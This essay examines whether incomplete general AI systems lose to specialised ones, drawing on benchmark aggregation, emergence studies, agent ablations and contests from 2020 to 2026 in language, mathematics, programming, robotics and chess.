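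GPT-5's zero for storing memories should make its geometric mean zero, but it gets 16% because the paper replaces zeros with a tiny positive floor. The choice of floor strongly affects the result, though it doesn't reflect anything GPT-5 did. For the profile that adds up to 57%, the geometric mean is about 15% with a floor of one-millionth of full marks, 39% with a floor of 1%, and 8% with a floor of one-billionth.

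The same issue comes up inside each ability. A weighted average of its component skills gives GPT-5 70% for on-the-spot reasoning. An unweighted geometric mean gives it 5%, because it failed one test, which required working out unstated rules from feedback.

Choosing a mean requires an assumption about how abilities work together. Someone who uses the arithmetic mean assumes that a point gained in one ability is worth as much as a point gained in any other. Someone who uses the harmonic mean assumes that a severe weakness drags down the whole system. Both means use the same test scores, so the scores can't show which assumption is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of the ten-ability scheme. Psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, but whoever applies the scheme still has to decide how to weight them, treat memory and combine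 the scores.

The assumption matters for decisions about research. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* considers a case in which developers raise GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0 to 30%. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from zero, or from the value set by the floor, to 54%.

To find out which mean is best, researchers would have to measure the abilities separately and see which way of combining them best predicts performance on tasks that need several at once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* makes a small attempt at this. It notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different hard benchmark. This is weak support because it covers only two models and percentages on different benchmarks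 have no common scale. Harder questions would have lowered the benchmark scores without any change in the models.

The right value of *p* may depend on the task. A score of zero for storing memories hardly matters when a model has to prove a theorem in one sitting, but it could severely limit the model in a job that lasts for months.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

If general intelligence depended on many parts being in place, abilities might appear suddenly. Researchers have debated for several years whether this happens as language models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

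In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors replied that the jumps might be a "mirage" created by the scoring rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a score that counts only completely correct answers can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with the same probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the share of completely correct answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. A tester who gave credit for each digit would see steady progress.

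Later work found that scoring explains some of the jumps but not all of them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only after a model's average error in predicting text falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains with continuous scores. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that transformers can solve only if they have a minimum number of layers.

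Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, networks that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained just one network at each size could still see a sudden jump if one network failed and the next size up succeeded. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them.

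The experiment also found a threshold at three layers. Deeper networks did better, but those with fewer than three layers lacked something essential and could not succeed. Having three or more layers made success possible but did not guarantee it.

These results give Loosemore's point some support. Networks with the same design and training data ended up behaving very differently because their random starting points differed. But developers could overcome the problem by training again or building a larger network, so it wasn't the kind of trap Loosemore feared.

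Zhao and colleagues also found two groups among copies of a language model. They took a small model, randomly reset its final layers 80 times, and continued training each copy. With a certain mix of training data, some copies scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test and others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The copies near zero had failed to learn the answer format. One small missing skill can therefore hide whatever else a system knows, much as the essay suggests, though this gap is easy to find and fix.

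The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) concludes that some discontinuities remain even with better measurement. It also argues that a sudden jump on a benchmark is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the physicists' sense. A simple mechanism inside the network that explains the ability would be more convincing evidence. Researchers have found such evidence for only a handful of abilities, and most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested in this way.

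This debate offers only indirect evidence about the synergy premise because it compares small models with large ones, not complete systems with incomplete ones. A sudden jump may come from the scoring rule, chance or a minimum model size, even if no separate parts interact to improve performance. And smooth improvement in one ability does not rule out synergy between that ability and others.

### Agents with parts removed

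In ablation studies, a more direct test, engineers remove one component from a working system and measure how much worse it performs. They often do this with agents, whose harnesses have identifiable parts for memory, planning and tool use.

Many of the losses are moderate. *HyMem* (2026) describes an agent for long research and assistance tasks that keeps structured records of its goals and progress. Removing this memory management lowered its success rate by 9.0 percentage points on one benchmark and 18.6 on another. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) tested an agent on simulated household tasks. The agent still usually succeeded without its memory for the stages of a task. Its success rate fell by only 4.48 points, but its average run grew from 14.6 steps to 20.3.

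Losses can also be larger. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports a case in which tasks spanned several sessions and depended on one another. Completion fell from over 80% to about 45% when an agent that relied on long inputs replaced one that actively managed its memory.

Memory also affects how well frontier models perform. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that improved its memory.

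The large loss in the survey came on long tasks where later work depended on earlier work. That fits the essay's 50-step example, in which a small weakness at each step makes overall failure almost certain. But an agent that completes 45% of its tasks fails much less often than the example suggests.

If an agent does worse without memory, memory may help the other parts or be useful by itself. Removing one part at a time can't show which, so researchers need to test combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (the model reviewing its progress after each step).

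The results count against the synergy premise. A small language model answered questions that required several pieces of information, and its average score over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. On school mathematics problems, the best combination had three components and solved 43%, while the full set solved 24%. In every setting that Liu tested, at least one incomplete agent matched or beat the complete one.

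Liu also tested how well the question-answering scores fit a simple sum in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The sum accounted for about 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations. Allowing pairs of components to interact worsened the predictions for combinations left out of the calculation. If the components had strong synergy, the simple sum should have fit poorly.

Structured reasoning and reflection were a possible exception, because they seem to have helped each other. In the run that covered every combination, tools alone scored 0.284. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212, but adding both lowered it only to 0.271. Liu treats this finding as tentative. The harm from extra components also shrank in larger models and nearly disappeared in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

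Agents without tools scored close to zero, but removing the tools component also removed the command for submitting an answer. The low scores are therefore weak evidence on whether one missing part disables the rest, and on how reasoning depends on tools.

In *Who's the MVP?* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues ran a similar study with 16 combinations of planning, reasoning, action and reflection, on more than 1,500 tasks. They ran each component on either a weak or a stronger language model instead of removing it. They then calculated each component's Shapley value, which is the average improvement it brings across all the combinations it could join. Combining components with high values brought predictable gains.

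The Shapley value is a good way to decide which component to improve, but it can hide synergy. If two components add nothing separately and 100 points together, each has a Shapley value of 50. Two independent components that each add 50 points also have Shapley values of 50. Telling these cases apart requires the scores for each combination of components.

All these studies have a limitation that matters for the 2011 argument. Liu's planning component was a short instruction to plan, and the memory component was an instruction to keep track of what the model had found. Deleting these instructions did not remove the model's own ability to plan and remember within a task. Liu's tasks also allowed only four reasoning steps, too few for planning or memory to matter much. Yang and colleagues also kept a working language model in every position.

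The steep fall in performance in the essay's illustration looks wrong as a general rule for language models and the agents built on them, although a missing part can greatly reduce performance on long tasks. OpenCog might lose much more than a language agent when a part is missing, because its designers divided the work among specialised processes and gave it no single component that could do most tasks passably alone.

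## Why specialised systems win single tests, and when general ones overtake them

A specialised system can beat a general one even when missing parts barely reduce the general system's performance. The specialised system's builders have to succeed at only one task, and a test of that task doesn't measure any other ability.

### What specialisation buys

Every system has a limited size and limited time to act, and a specialised one can devote all of both to its task. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that the largest specialised models in wide use for robot control have about 15 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have trillions. The small models are also fast. π0, for example, computes a second of movement in 73 milliseconds, whereas Astra stops for seconds at a time to think. Robocurve,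 an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's general model Opus 5 could put a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

Builders can also put their own knowledge of the task into the program. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) attributes the strength of the best chess engines to decades of accumulated knowledge, including efficient ways to represent the board, tables of solved endgames, and rules for searching ahead that developers tuned over millions of games. This knowledge would not help a program with an unrelated task such as translating a letter.

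For many fixed tasks, practice data is also plentiful. A chess program can generate as many games as its computing budget allows. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a small language model joined to part of a chess engine. Its makers trained it in seven rounds on the results of searching for good moves, and its Elo rating rose from 1782 to 2697. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means an expected score of about 91%.

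Finally, builders of a specialised system put no effort into making its abilities work with other abilities. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot broke the human record for the 100 metres. But Understanding Robots reports that the robots in the race ran into a barrier instead of stopping as a human runner would, and one caught fire.

Chollet (2019) generalised from such advantages in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that experimenters who can give a system unlimited prior knowledge or training data can bring it to any level of skill at a given task, which hides how well it copes with anything new. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have used general intelligence to learn it, whereas a chess program's skill may reflect the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires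 new skills, not how much skill it has.

Nobody can generate a million solved examples of a problem that mathematicians have never solved, so skill at research is harder to gain from training data than skill at chess. Chollet's point also applies to general models. A model trained on most of the public internet may have seen thousands of questions like those on a test, and its win over a specialist may partly reflect that exposure.

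### What favours general systems

A general system can gain from transfer, where learning one thing improves performance on another. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) compared models' robot control on RoboDojo, the benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, with their scores on four benchmarks that involve no robot control: general visual understanding, reasoning about physical scenes, finding items on a screen, and writing code. All four correlated positively with robot performance, and finding items on a screen correlated least. These correlations are weak evidence of transfer, though, because a developer with more money may make a model that is better at everything.

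A training experiment gives more direct evidence. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to control robots by writing short programs. Training on only 45 task instances from one benchmark raised its success rate on a different benchmark from 14.0% to 52.4%. Part of what the model learned may have been how to use the programming interface, which both benchmarks shared, but that skill still carried over from one to the other.

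General systems also benefit from shared investment. A company that improves its model's reasoning for programmers may also improve the model's control of robots without trying to. OpenAI promoted Astra mainly for computer work, and much of the early evidence of its skill with robots came from outside testers. Robocurve's success rate at placing a block into a bowl was 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 and 95% with Astra.

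The best-known argument that general methods will win is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He wrote that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build in human knowledge get an improvement soon, but over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake theirs.

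One of Sutton's examples is the 1997 match in which Deep Blue, the standard case of narrow AI, beat Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue won through a massive, deep search of possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Sutton's claim is about general *methods*, such as search and learning, which people can also use to build a system that does only one thing. His lesson predicts that a chess program that searches or learns will beat one full of human rules, but not that a system with many abilities will beat a narrow one that uses the same methods.

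The second prediction also depends on transfer and shared investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a specialised model with one unit of computation and a general model with 1,000 units. If 1% of the general training helps with the specialist's task, the general model has ten units of useful training. If only 0.01% helps, it has a tenth of a unit and will probably lose. The crossover is the point at which a general system first beats the best specialised system on a task. On this account, it should come early where broad knowledge helps and late or never where it does not.

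### Language, games and expert questions, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, the usual way to get a good score on a language test was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on thousands of examples of that one task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) instead tested OpenAI's GPT-3 by putting a few examples of each task in its input, without changing its parameters. How well GPT-3 did against fine-tuned systems depended on the task. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the best fine-tuned system. But it did no better than guessing when it had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

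Google DeepMind's Gato showed more clearly how breadth can lower performance on individual tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna et al., 2022) describes how one network was trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned largely by imitating records of specialised agents, and it scored more than half as high as the experts on over 450 tasks. On Atari, the single-task agents that had produced the records still beat it. Gato matched or exceeded the average human on 23 games, while a version trained only on Atari exceeded human scores on 44.

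In 2023, a general model beat a specialised one on a financial test. Bloomberg had trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on text that was about half financial. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared its published results with their own tests of GPT-4. BloombergGPT correctly answered 43% of linked numerical questions about company reports, and GPT-4 about three-quarters. Fine-tuned models were still better at picking out names in financial documents. GPT-4 was probably much larger than BloombergGPT, so the results reflect differences in budget as well as specialisation.

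In medicine, specialised and general models took turns in the lead. On a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Google's specially tuned Med-PaLM scored 67.6% in December 2022. GPT-4 reached 81.4% in March 2023, and Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May. In November, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported 90.2% for GPT-4 with no additional medical training. The model was general, but the researchers had worked hard on how they prompted it. Their software found similar solved questions to show the model, had it write out its reasoning, and combined its answers over several orderings of the options.

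### Mathematics and programming

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

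This was a loose crossover, since the two years had different problems. Google had also given its 2025 model extra training on mathematical reasoning and some general hints about olympiad problems. But it no longer used separate systems for geometry and formal proof.

General models have since begun contributing to research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's general model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, so a narrow program, the proof checker, could confirm each step, but no specialised system had found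 the proof.

Programming offers an unusually close comparison, because one company built both sides. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI report, starts from o1, a general model that reasons in writing before it answers. Engineers made a specialised version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. They trained o1 further on programming and designed a procedure for choosing answers:

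1. Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Run the programs on test inputs that the model has written, and group those that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

Each layer of specialisation improved o1's rating on simulated contests from the website CodeForces. The rating rose from 1673 to 1807 with the extra training, to 2092 with a simple filter that rejected programs failing the public tests, and to 2214 with the full procedure. An early version of o3, OpenAI's next general model, then reached 2724 without the procedure.

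The olympiad results followed the same order. o1-ioi competed live and scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the human field. Choosing its submissions at random would have earned 156. When OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions, it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. For o3, OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

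The contest does not isolate the effect of generality, because o3 also had more reinforcement learning and more recent training data. But it does show how a general system can overtake a specialised one. For problems whose answers were hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow, simple program that was easy to get right, then compared its output with that of a faster program. Nobody had designed this step for o3, which had learned a version of what engineers had built into o1-ioi by hand.

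Specialisation soon proved useful again. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn. This procedure resembled the one o3 had made unnecessary, and it brought the openly available model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combined a similar idea with purpose-made training data and tested the results on the 2026 olympiad too. A newer general model may beat last year's specialised one, and a specialised version of the newer model may then beat both. The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 was as much between two generations of model as between a specialised system and a general one.

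### Robots in 2026

Reversals between specialised and general systems came fastest in robot control. General models had shown some promise at planning. Jacobs's *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* describes a 2025 test in which models directed a robot vacuum cleaner to fetch butter in an office. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, did best of the models, completing 40% of tasks. It beat Gemini ER 1.5, a related model that Google had tuned for robots. People completed 95%. The test involved little fine control, because the vacuum cleaner drove itself to whatever point the model chose.

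General models were much worse than a specialised one at precise movement. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on commanding a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. In July 2026 the best of them completed 5.5%, while the specialised robot model MolmoAct scored 86% on the same benchmark. General models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct and could accept or change its movements, but they still did worse than MolmoAct alone. The strongest general model changed its movements too often. But several general models made some progress on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all.

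Two months later, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, with 50 attempts at each task for most models. The models saw camera images and chose positions for the robot's grippers. One of them, Astra, succeeded in 22.5% of attempts on average, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of 40 specialised systems. Unlike the specialised systems, Astra received a short description of each task and its scoring stages. The older GPT-5.5 had the same controls and descriptions but succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts, so the descriptions alone do not explain Astra's result.

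The average combines very different results on individual tasks. Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts to push a T-shaped block into place, while no specialised system reached 1%. It never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts.

By 9 October a new specialised system, VPP2, had reached 32.3% and retaken the lead. Si and colleagues then let Astra write programs instead of naming one gripper position at a time, and its success rate rose to 51.6%. Astra beat every specialised system on 22 of the 42 tasks and narrowly led in the precision category, where it had been weakest. Yet it never managed to press a button a given number of times, which VPP2 did in 96% of attempts. One likely reason is that Astra's feedback did not show whether a press had worked.

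This winning system was only partly general. Si and colleagues had written a library of basic movements for that robot, and a separate model found the outlines of objects in the images. Another mixture of general and specialised parts also beat Astra alone. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra worked with the specialised model π0.5, which supplied 86% of the movements. Together they earned 62.6 points out of 100 on ten RoboDojo tasks, counting partial credit. Astra alone earned 37.8, and published results suggest about 24 for π0.5 alone. Comparing the two models only separately would therefore miss that the combination worked best.

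General models do less well in tests on real robot arms, though they have improved quickly. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on six tasks, allowing 40 actions per attempt. The best average score was 48.4%, mostly from partly finished tasks. The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, but that rate can't last because one more doubling would bring it close to 100%. The paper suggests that general models may one day rival specialised ones, but it didn't test any specialised systems.

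The same limitation applies to a November test in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practised five times on each of ten household and industrial tasks, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It mastered the toy piano, but none of the nine models put any laundry into the washing machine. A separate, specialised controller kept the robot balanced throughout, which was the work general models had found hardest in July. Because the test had no specialised competitor for the whole task, it measures progress but can't show whether general models have overtaken specialised ones.

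AI models still cannot complete longer jobs. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a test from late November 2026 in which nine models had to complete entire workflows, such as preparing a drink, with a simulated robot body. None finished any of the 16 workflows, though the best model completed 46 of 80 separate steps that the testers had set up in advance.

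### Where specialised systems still lead

Specialised systems still clearly lead in driving. Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* describes a test in which four general models tried to steer a real car along a 130-metre course marked with cones. Only Astra finished, on its second attempt, at no more than about 13 kilometres an hour and with a person's foot over the brake. Waymo's purpose-built taxis already carry passengers without a safety driver.

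Chess engines are even further ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for the engine Stockfish and 3444 for another engine, Leela Chess Zero. In October, Queen outscored versions of OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini by more than 600 and 450 points respectively. Those figures come from a different rating scale, but Queen's makers placed it below Leela, so the general models are far behind the engines. *Game Arena* (2026), which has general models play one another, uses Stockfish to find their mistakes.

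Queen also shows how hard it can be to credit a win to either specialised or general AI. Its chess strength came almost entirely from the specialised part, a network taken from Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) points out that this network rates 2987 by itself, while the language model without it rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

A general system can also build a narrow one. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* collected chess engines that AI coding agents had written, and the best had a rating of about 2100. Most sessions ended when progress stalled on a modest budget, so 2100 is not the limit of what agents can build. A general model that is allowed to write and run programs could also download Stockfish and play equally well, so the result of a contest between general and narrow systems depends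 on which tools the rules allow.

In protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, specialised systems lead mainly because general ones have hardly competed. Researchers usually compare the specialised systems with one another and with older scientific methods, not with language models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from decades of laboratory measurements. GraphCast, the company's weather model, learned from about 40 years of weather records, and in 2023 it beat a leading physics-based forecasting system on about 90% of the measures in its test. A language model asked for a protein's structure would give a better answer by running AlphaFold than by guessing.

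Specialised systems can easily be trained to do well at chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting because the task stays the same, data is plentiful, and knowledge of unrelated subjects such as law or cookery adds little. General models overtake them mainly where problems vary and the solver has to understand what each one requires.

| Task | Specialised system | General system | Latest winner | Crossover |
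|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Best fine-tuned model, 89.0 | GPT-3, 71.8 | Specialised (2020) | No direct rematch |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Best fine-tuned model, 68.0% | GPT-3, 71.2% | General | 2020 |
| Atari games | Single-task agents | Gato | Specialised (2022) | No direct rematch |
| Questions on company reports | BloombergGPT, 43% | GPT-4, about 75% | General | 2023 |
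| Medical exam questions | Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% | GPT-4, 90.2% | General | March 2023; lead lost in May, regained in November |
| Mathematical olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 of 42 (2024) | Gemini and OpenAI models, 35 of 42 (2025) | General | 2025, on different problems |
| 2024 programming olympiad | o1-ioi, 213 of 600 | o3, 396 of 600 | General | By February 2025 |
| Simulated robot arms (RoboDojo) | VPP2, 32.3% | Astra writing programs, 51.6% | General, with specialised parts | September 2026; lead lost and regained by October |
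| Chess | Stockfish, Leela | Sol, Gemini | Specialised | None |
| Road driving | Waymo | Astra | Specialised | None |
| Protein structure, weather | AlphaFold, GraphCast | No established entrant | Specialised | None |

### What the contests mean for the simpler-rival premise

The third premise of the 2011 argument is that for any task, some much simpler system does better than an incomplete general one. This is false as a prediction about programs people have built. GPT-4 beat systems made specially for finance and medicine, even though it had large gaps on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability scheme.

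Goertzel and Wigmore could reply that a better simple program might exist even if nobody has written it. The robot contests partly support that reply, since a new specialised system overtook Astra's first result within a month. But the claim is trivial if the builders may know the answers in advance, because once mathematicians have a proof, a program that only prints it will "solve" the problem. The premise is interesting only if the builders must produce the simple program without already having the solution, and no one has a good candidate for such a program in research mathematics.

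The specialised systems were not always simpler. Stockfish and the small robot models are much simpler than a frontier language model, but o1-ioi was a general model with further training and a complicated selection procedure. In such cases, the specialist won by adding to a general system, the reverse of what the premise describes.

A weaker version of the premise is true, which is that specialised systems often lead for a time. General systems have often won soon after losing to one. General models scored 5.5% on one robot benchmark in July 2026 and took first place on another in September. A funder who took the July result as proof that general models could not control robots would have been wrong by September. In programming, o3's higher score was reported less than half a year after o1-ioi's live entry.

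These reversals give little support to Goertzel and Wigmore's view that an unfinished system loses because it lacks essential parts. In most of these contests, the winner was a later model with more training, or the same model with a better way to act, and it still lacked lasting memory.

### The general systems that stayed behind

A list of cases where general systems overtook specialised ones makes early losses look more promising than they are, because people remember the general systems that recovered. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began in the late 1950s, handled formal puzzles but never became competitive across a wide range of practical tasks. OpenCog, the project behind the 2011 argument, has no widely known record of overtaking specialised systems. In Zhang and colleagues' robot test, Astra won, but the two other general models each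 succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts.

Studying only the general projects that eventually won can make an early loss look like a sign of later success. Suppose that 50 general projects all lose to specialised systems in their early years, and five of them later win. All five winners will have an early loss in their histories, but a project that has just lost has only a one-in-ten chance of winning later, the same as before the contest. If successful and unsuccessful projects all lose at first, an early loss is not evidence for or against any of them.

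Publication habits make the bias worse. A general model that beats the specialists makes news, while a laboratory may never publish the tests on which its model failed. Researchers can also pick benchmarks on which the general model is likely to do well. To estimate how often a general system that loses goes on to win, someone would have to list such systems when they lose and follow all of them, including those whose builders gave up.

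## Tests made of many tasks, and tests made of unseen tasks

A different narrow program might beat an unfinished general system on each test without any one of them beating it on every test. The best decathlete would probably lose each of the ten events to a specialist, but no specialist sprinter or shot-putter would win the decathlon.

Suppose a test battery has three tasks, and three specialised programs each score 90 on their own task and 5 on the other two, while a partially general system scores 40 on all three. On each task, the general system scores 50 points below the specialist. Averaged over the three tasks, though, it scores 40 and each specialist scores about 33.

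This is the case for the compound test that Russell Wallace proposed on the AGI mailing list. In the same discussion, Tim Tyler suggested using lots of tests and having a machine generate them. Goertzel thought a test made of many tasks would have its own problems.

### Grab-bag systems

A grab-bag system is a collection of specialised programs with a selector that chooses which one handles each problem. In the example, a bag containing all three specialists would average 90 if its selector never made a mistake. If a wrong choice scores 5, the selector only has to be right more than about 41% of the time for the bag to still beat the general system.

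In the comments on his essay with Wigmore, Goertzel wrote that an AGI would not outperform a grab-bag on an average of narrow tasks until it was "rather advanced". This closes the logical gap, but with a loss of simplicity. A bag for 10,000 tasks needs 10,000 programs, unless some of them can do several tasks, and the average score doesn't reflect the effort of building them.

Another commenter pointed out that such a collection would still be very useful. Someone who only wants the tasks done has no reason to prefer the general system. But the collection is a problem for people who want to use the score to measure generality.

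Richard Loosemore proposed looking at how a system acquired its skills. He would be interested in a robot that passed the coffee test only if it had learned other skills on the way to that one. Goertzel replied that someone could program in the final skill and have the robot reveal it step by step, as if it were growing up. To rule that out, testers would have to know what the builders had put into the robot.

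### How much each test counts

Another difficulty with Tyler's machine-generated tests is how to weight them. Goertzel objected that different systems will do best under different weightings. In this invented example, two systems take the same two tests.

| System | Language | Robot control | Average, equal weights | Average, language counts for 70% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80 | 20 | 50 | 62 |
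| B | 50 | 60 | 55 | 53 |

B leads when the tests count equally, but A leads when language gets more than about 57% of the weight. A law firm and a warehouse would have good reasons to choose different weights. Generating tests at random doesn't avoid the choice, because a generator that produces seven language tasks for every three robot tasks gives language a weight of 70%.

The choice of weighting would matter less if abilities rose and fell together, since most weightings would then rank systems in roughly the same order. In people, many mental abilities correlate, which is why a short intelligence test can predict performance on other tasks. Tyler wrote that testing intelligence was pretty much a solved problem, and Goertzel answered that this was true only of certain forms of *human* intelligence. The narrow programs that solved verbal analogies reasonably well had none of the many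 other useful abilities that people who are good at analogies tend to have.

McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, reviews proposed tests of AGI and strongly prefers batteries of tasks to single tasks, partly because researchers can show statistically that the results correlate with later performance. But researchers must establish that correlation again for each new kind of machine. Chollet therefore recommends that the makers of a general intelligence benchmark measure how well success on it predicts success on real-world tasks. Language models' scores on many text benchmarks correlate with one another, but the scores of a system built like OpenCog may not.

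### The Hutter Prize

Josh Jordan, the first commenter on the essay, asked why the Hutter Prize wasn't a good measure of progress that nobody could game. The prize rewards programs that compress a large sample of Wikipedia into less space than earlier entries. Compression depends on prediction, because a program can store predictable text in fewer bits. Predicting an encyclopedia well could draw on grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, so a single score might reflect many abilities.

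Goertzel thought entrants could achieve moderate gains by gaming the test, and he expected them to do this by adjusting the statistical models in existing compressors. A human-like mind connected to a compressor would probably do extremely well, but he saw no clear path from those adjustments to such a mind. He admitted that nobody had analysed the question rigorously and that he had no way to convince someone whose intuition differed.

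Later developments partly support each of them. Winning entries have mostly been refinements of existing compression programs, as Goertzel expected. But developers train language models to predict text, and as successive models got better at this, they also gained many other abilities. The middle ground that Goertzel doubted seems to exist, though the contest was poorly suited to finding it. Its rules limit computing resources and count the size of the decompression program, which keeps large language models out.

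Arthur Franz's *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* proposes a broader compression test as a measure of partial progress. A tester runs every possible program up to a certain length, for a limited time, and saves the outputs. The system being tested sees only the outputs and has to find short programs that produce them. Suppose an output is 1,000 bits long and the best program for it is 100 bits long. A system that finds a 300-bit program saves 700 of a possible 900 bits and scores 78%. Once the average score over all outputs is close to 100%, the tester raises the limit on program length.

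Franz's test requires a system to master all the simple problems before it moves on to harder ones. A narrow program typically solves a few complicated problems but fails at simple ones outside its field. For example, the Lempel-Ziv compression method works well on data whose statistical properties stay the same, but it can't efficiently compress some very simple sequences whose pattern changes. The test is practical only at low levels of complexity, because the number of programs doubles with each additional bit.

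### Tasks that nobody knew in advance

As a remedy, Goertzel accepted giving several AGI systems a wide variety of tasks kept secret beforehand and watching them learn. He expected most AGI programs to do very poorly on such a test until they were nearly complete. Results on Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark can help check this prediction.

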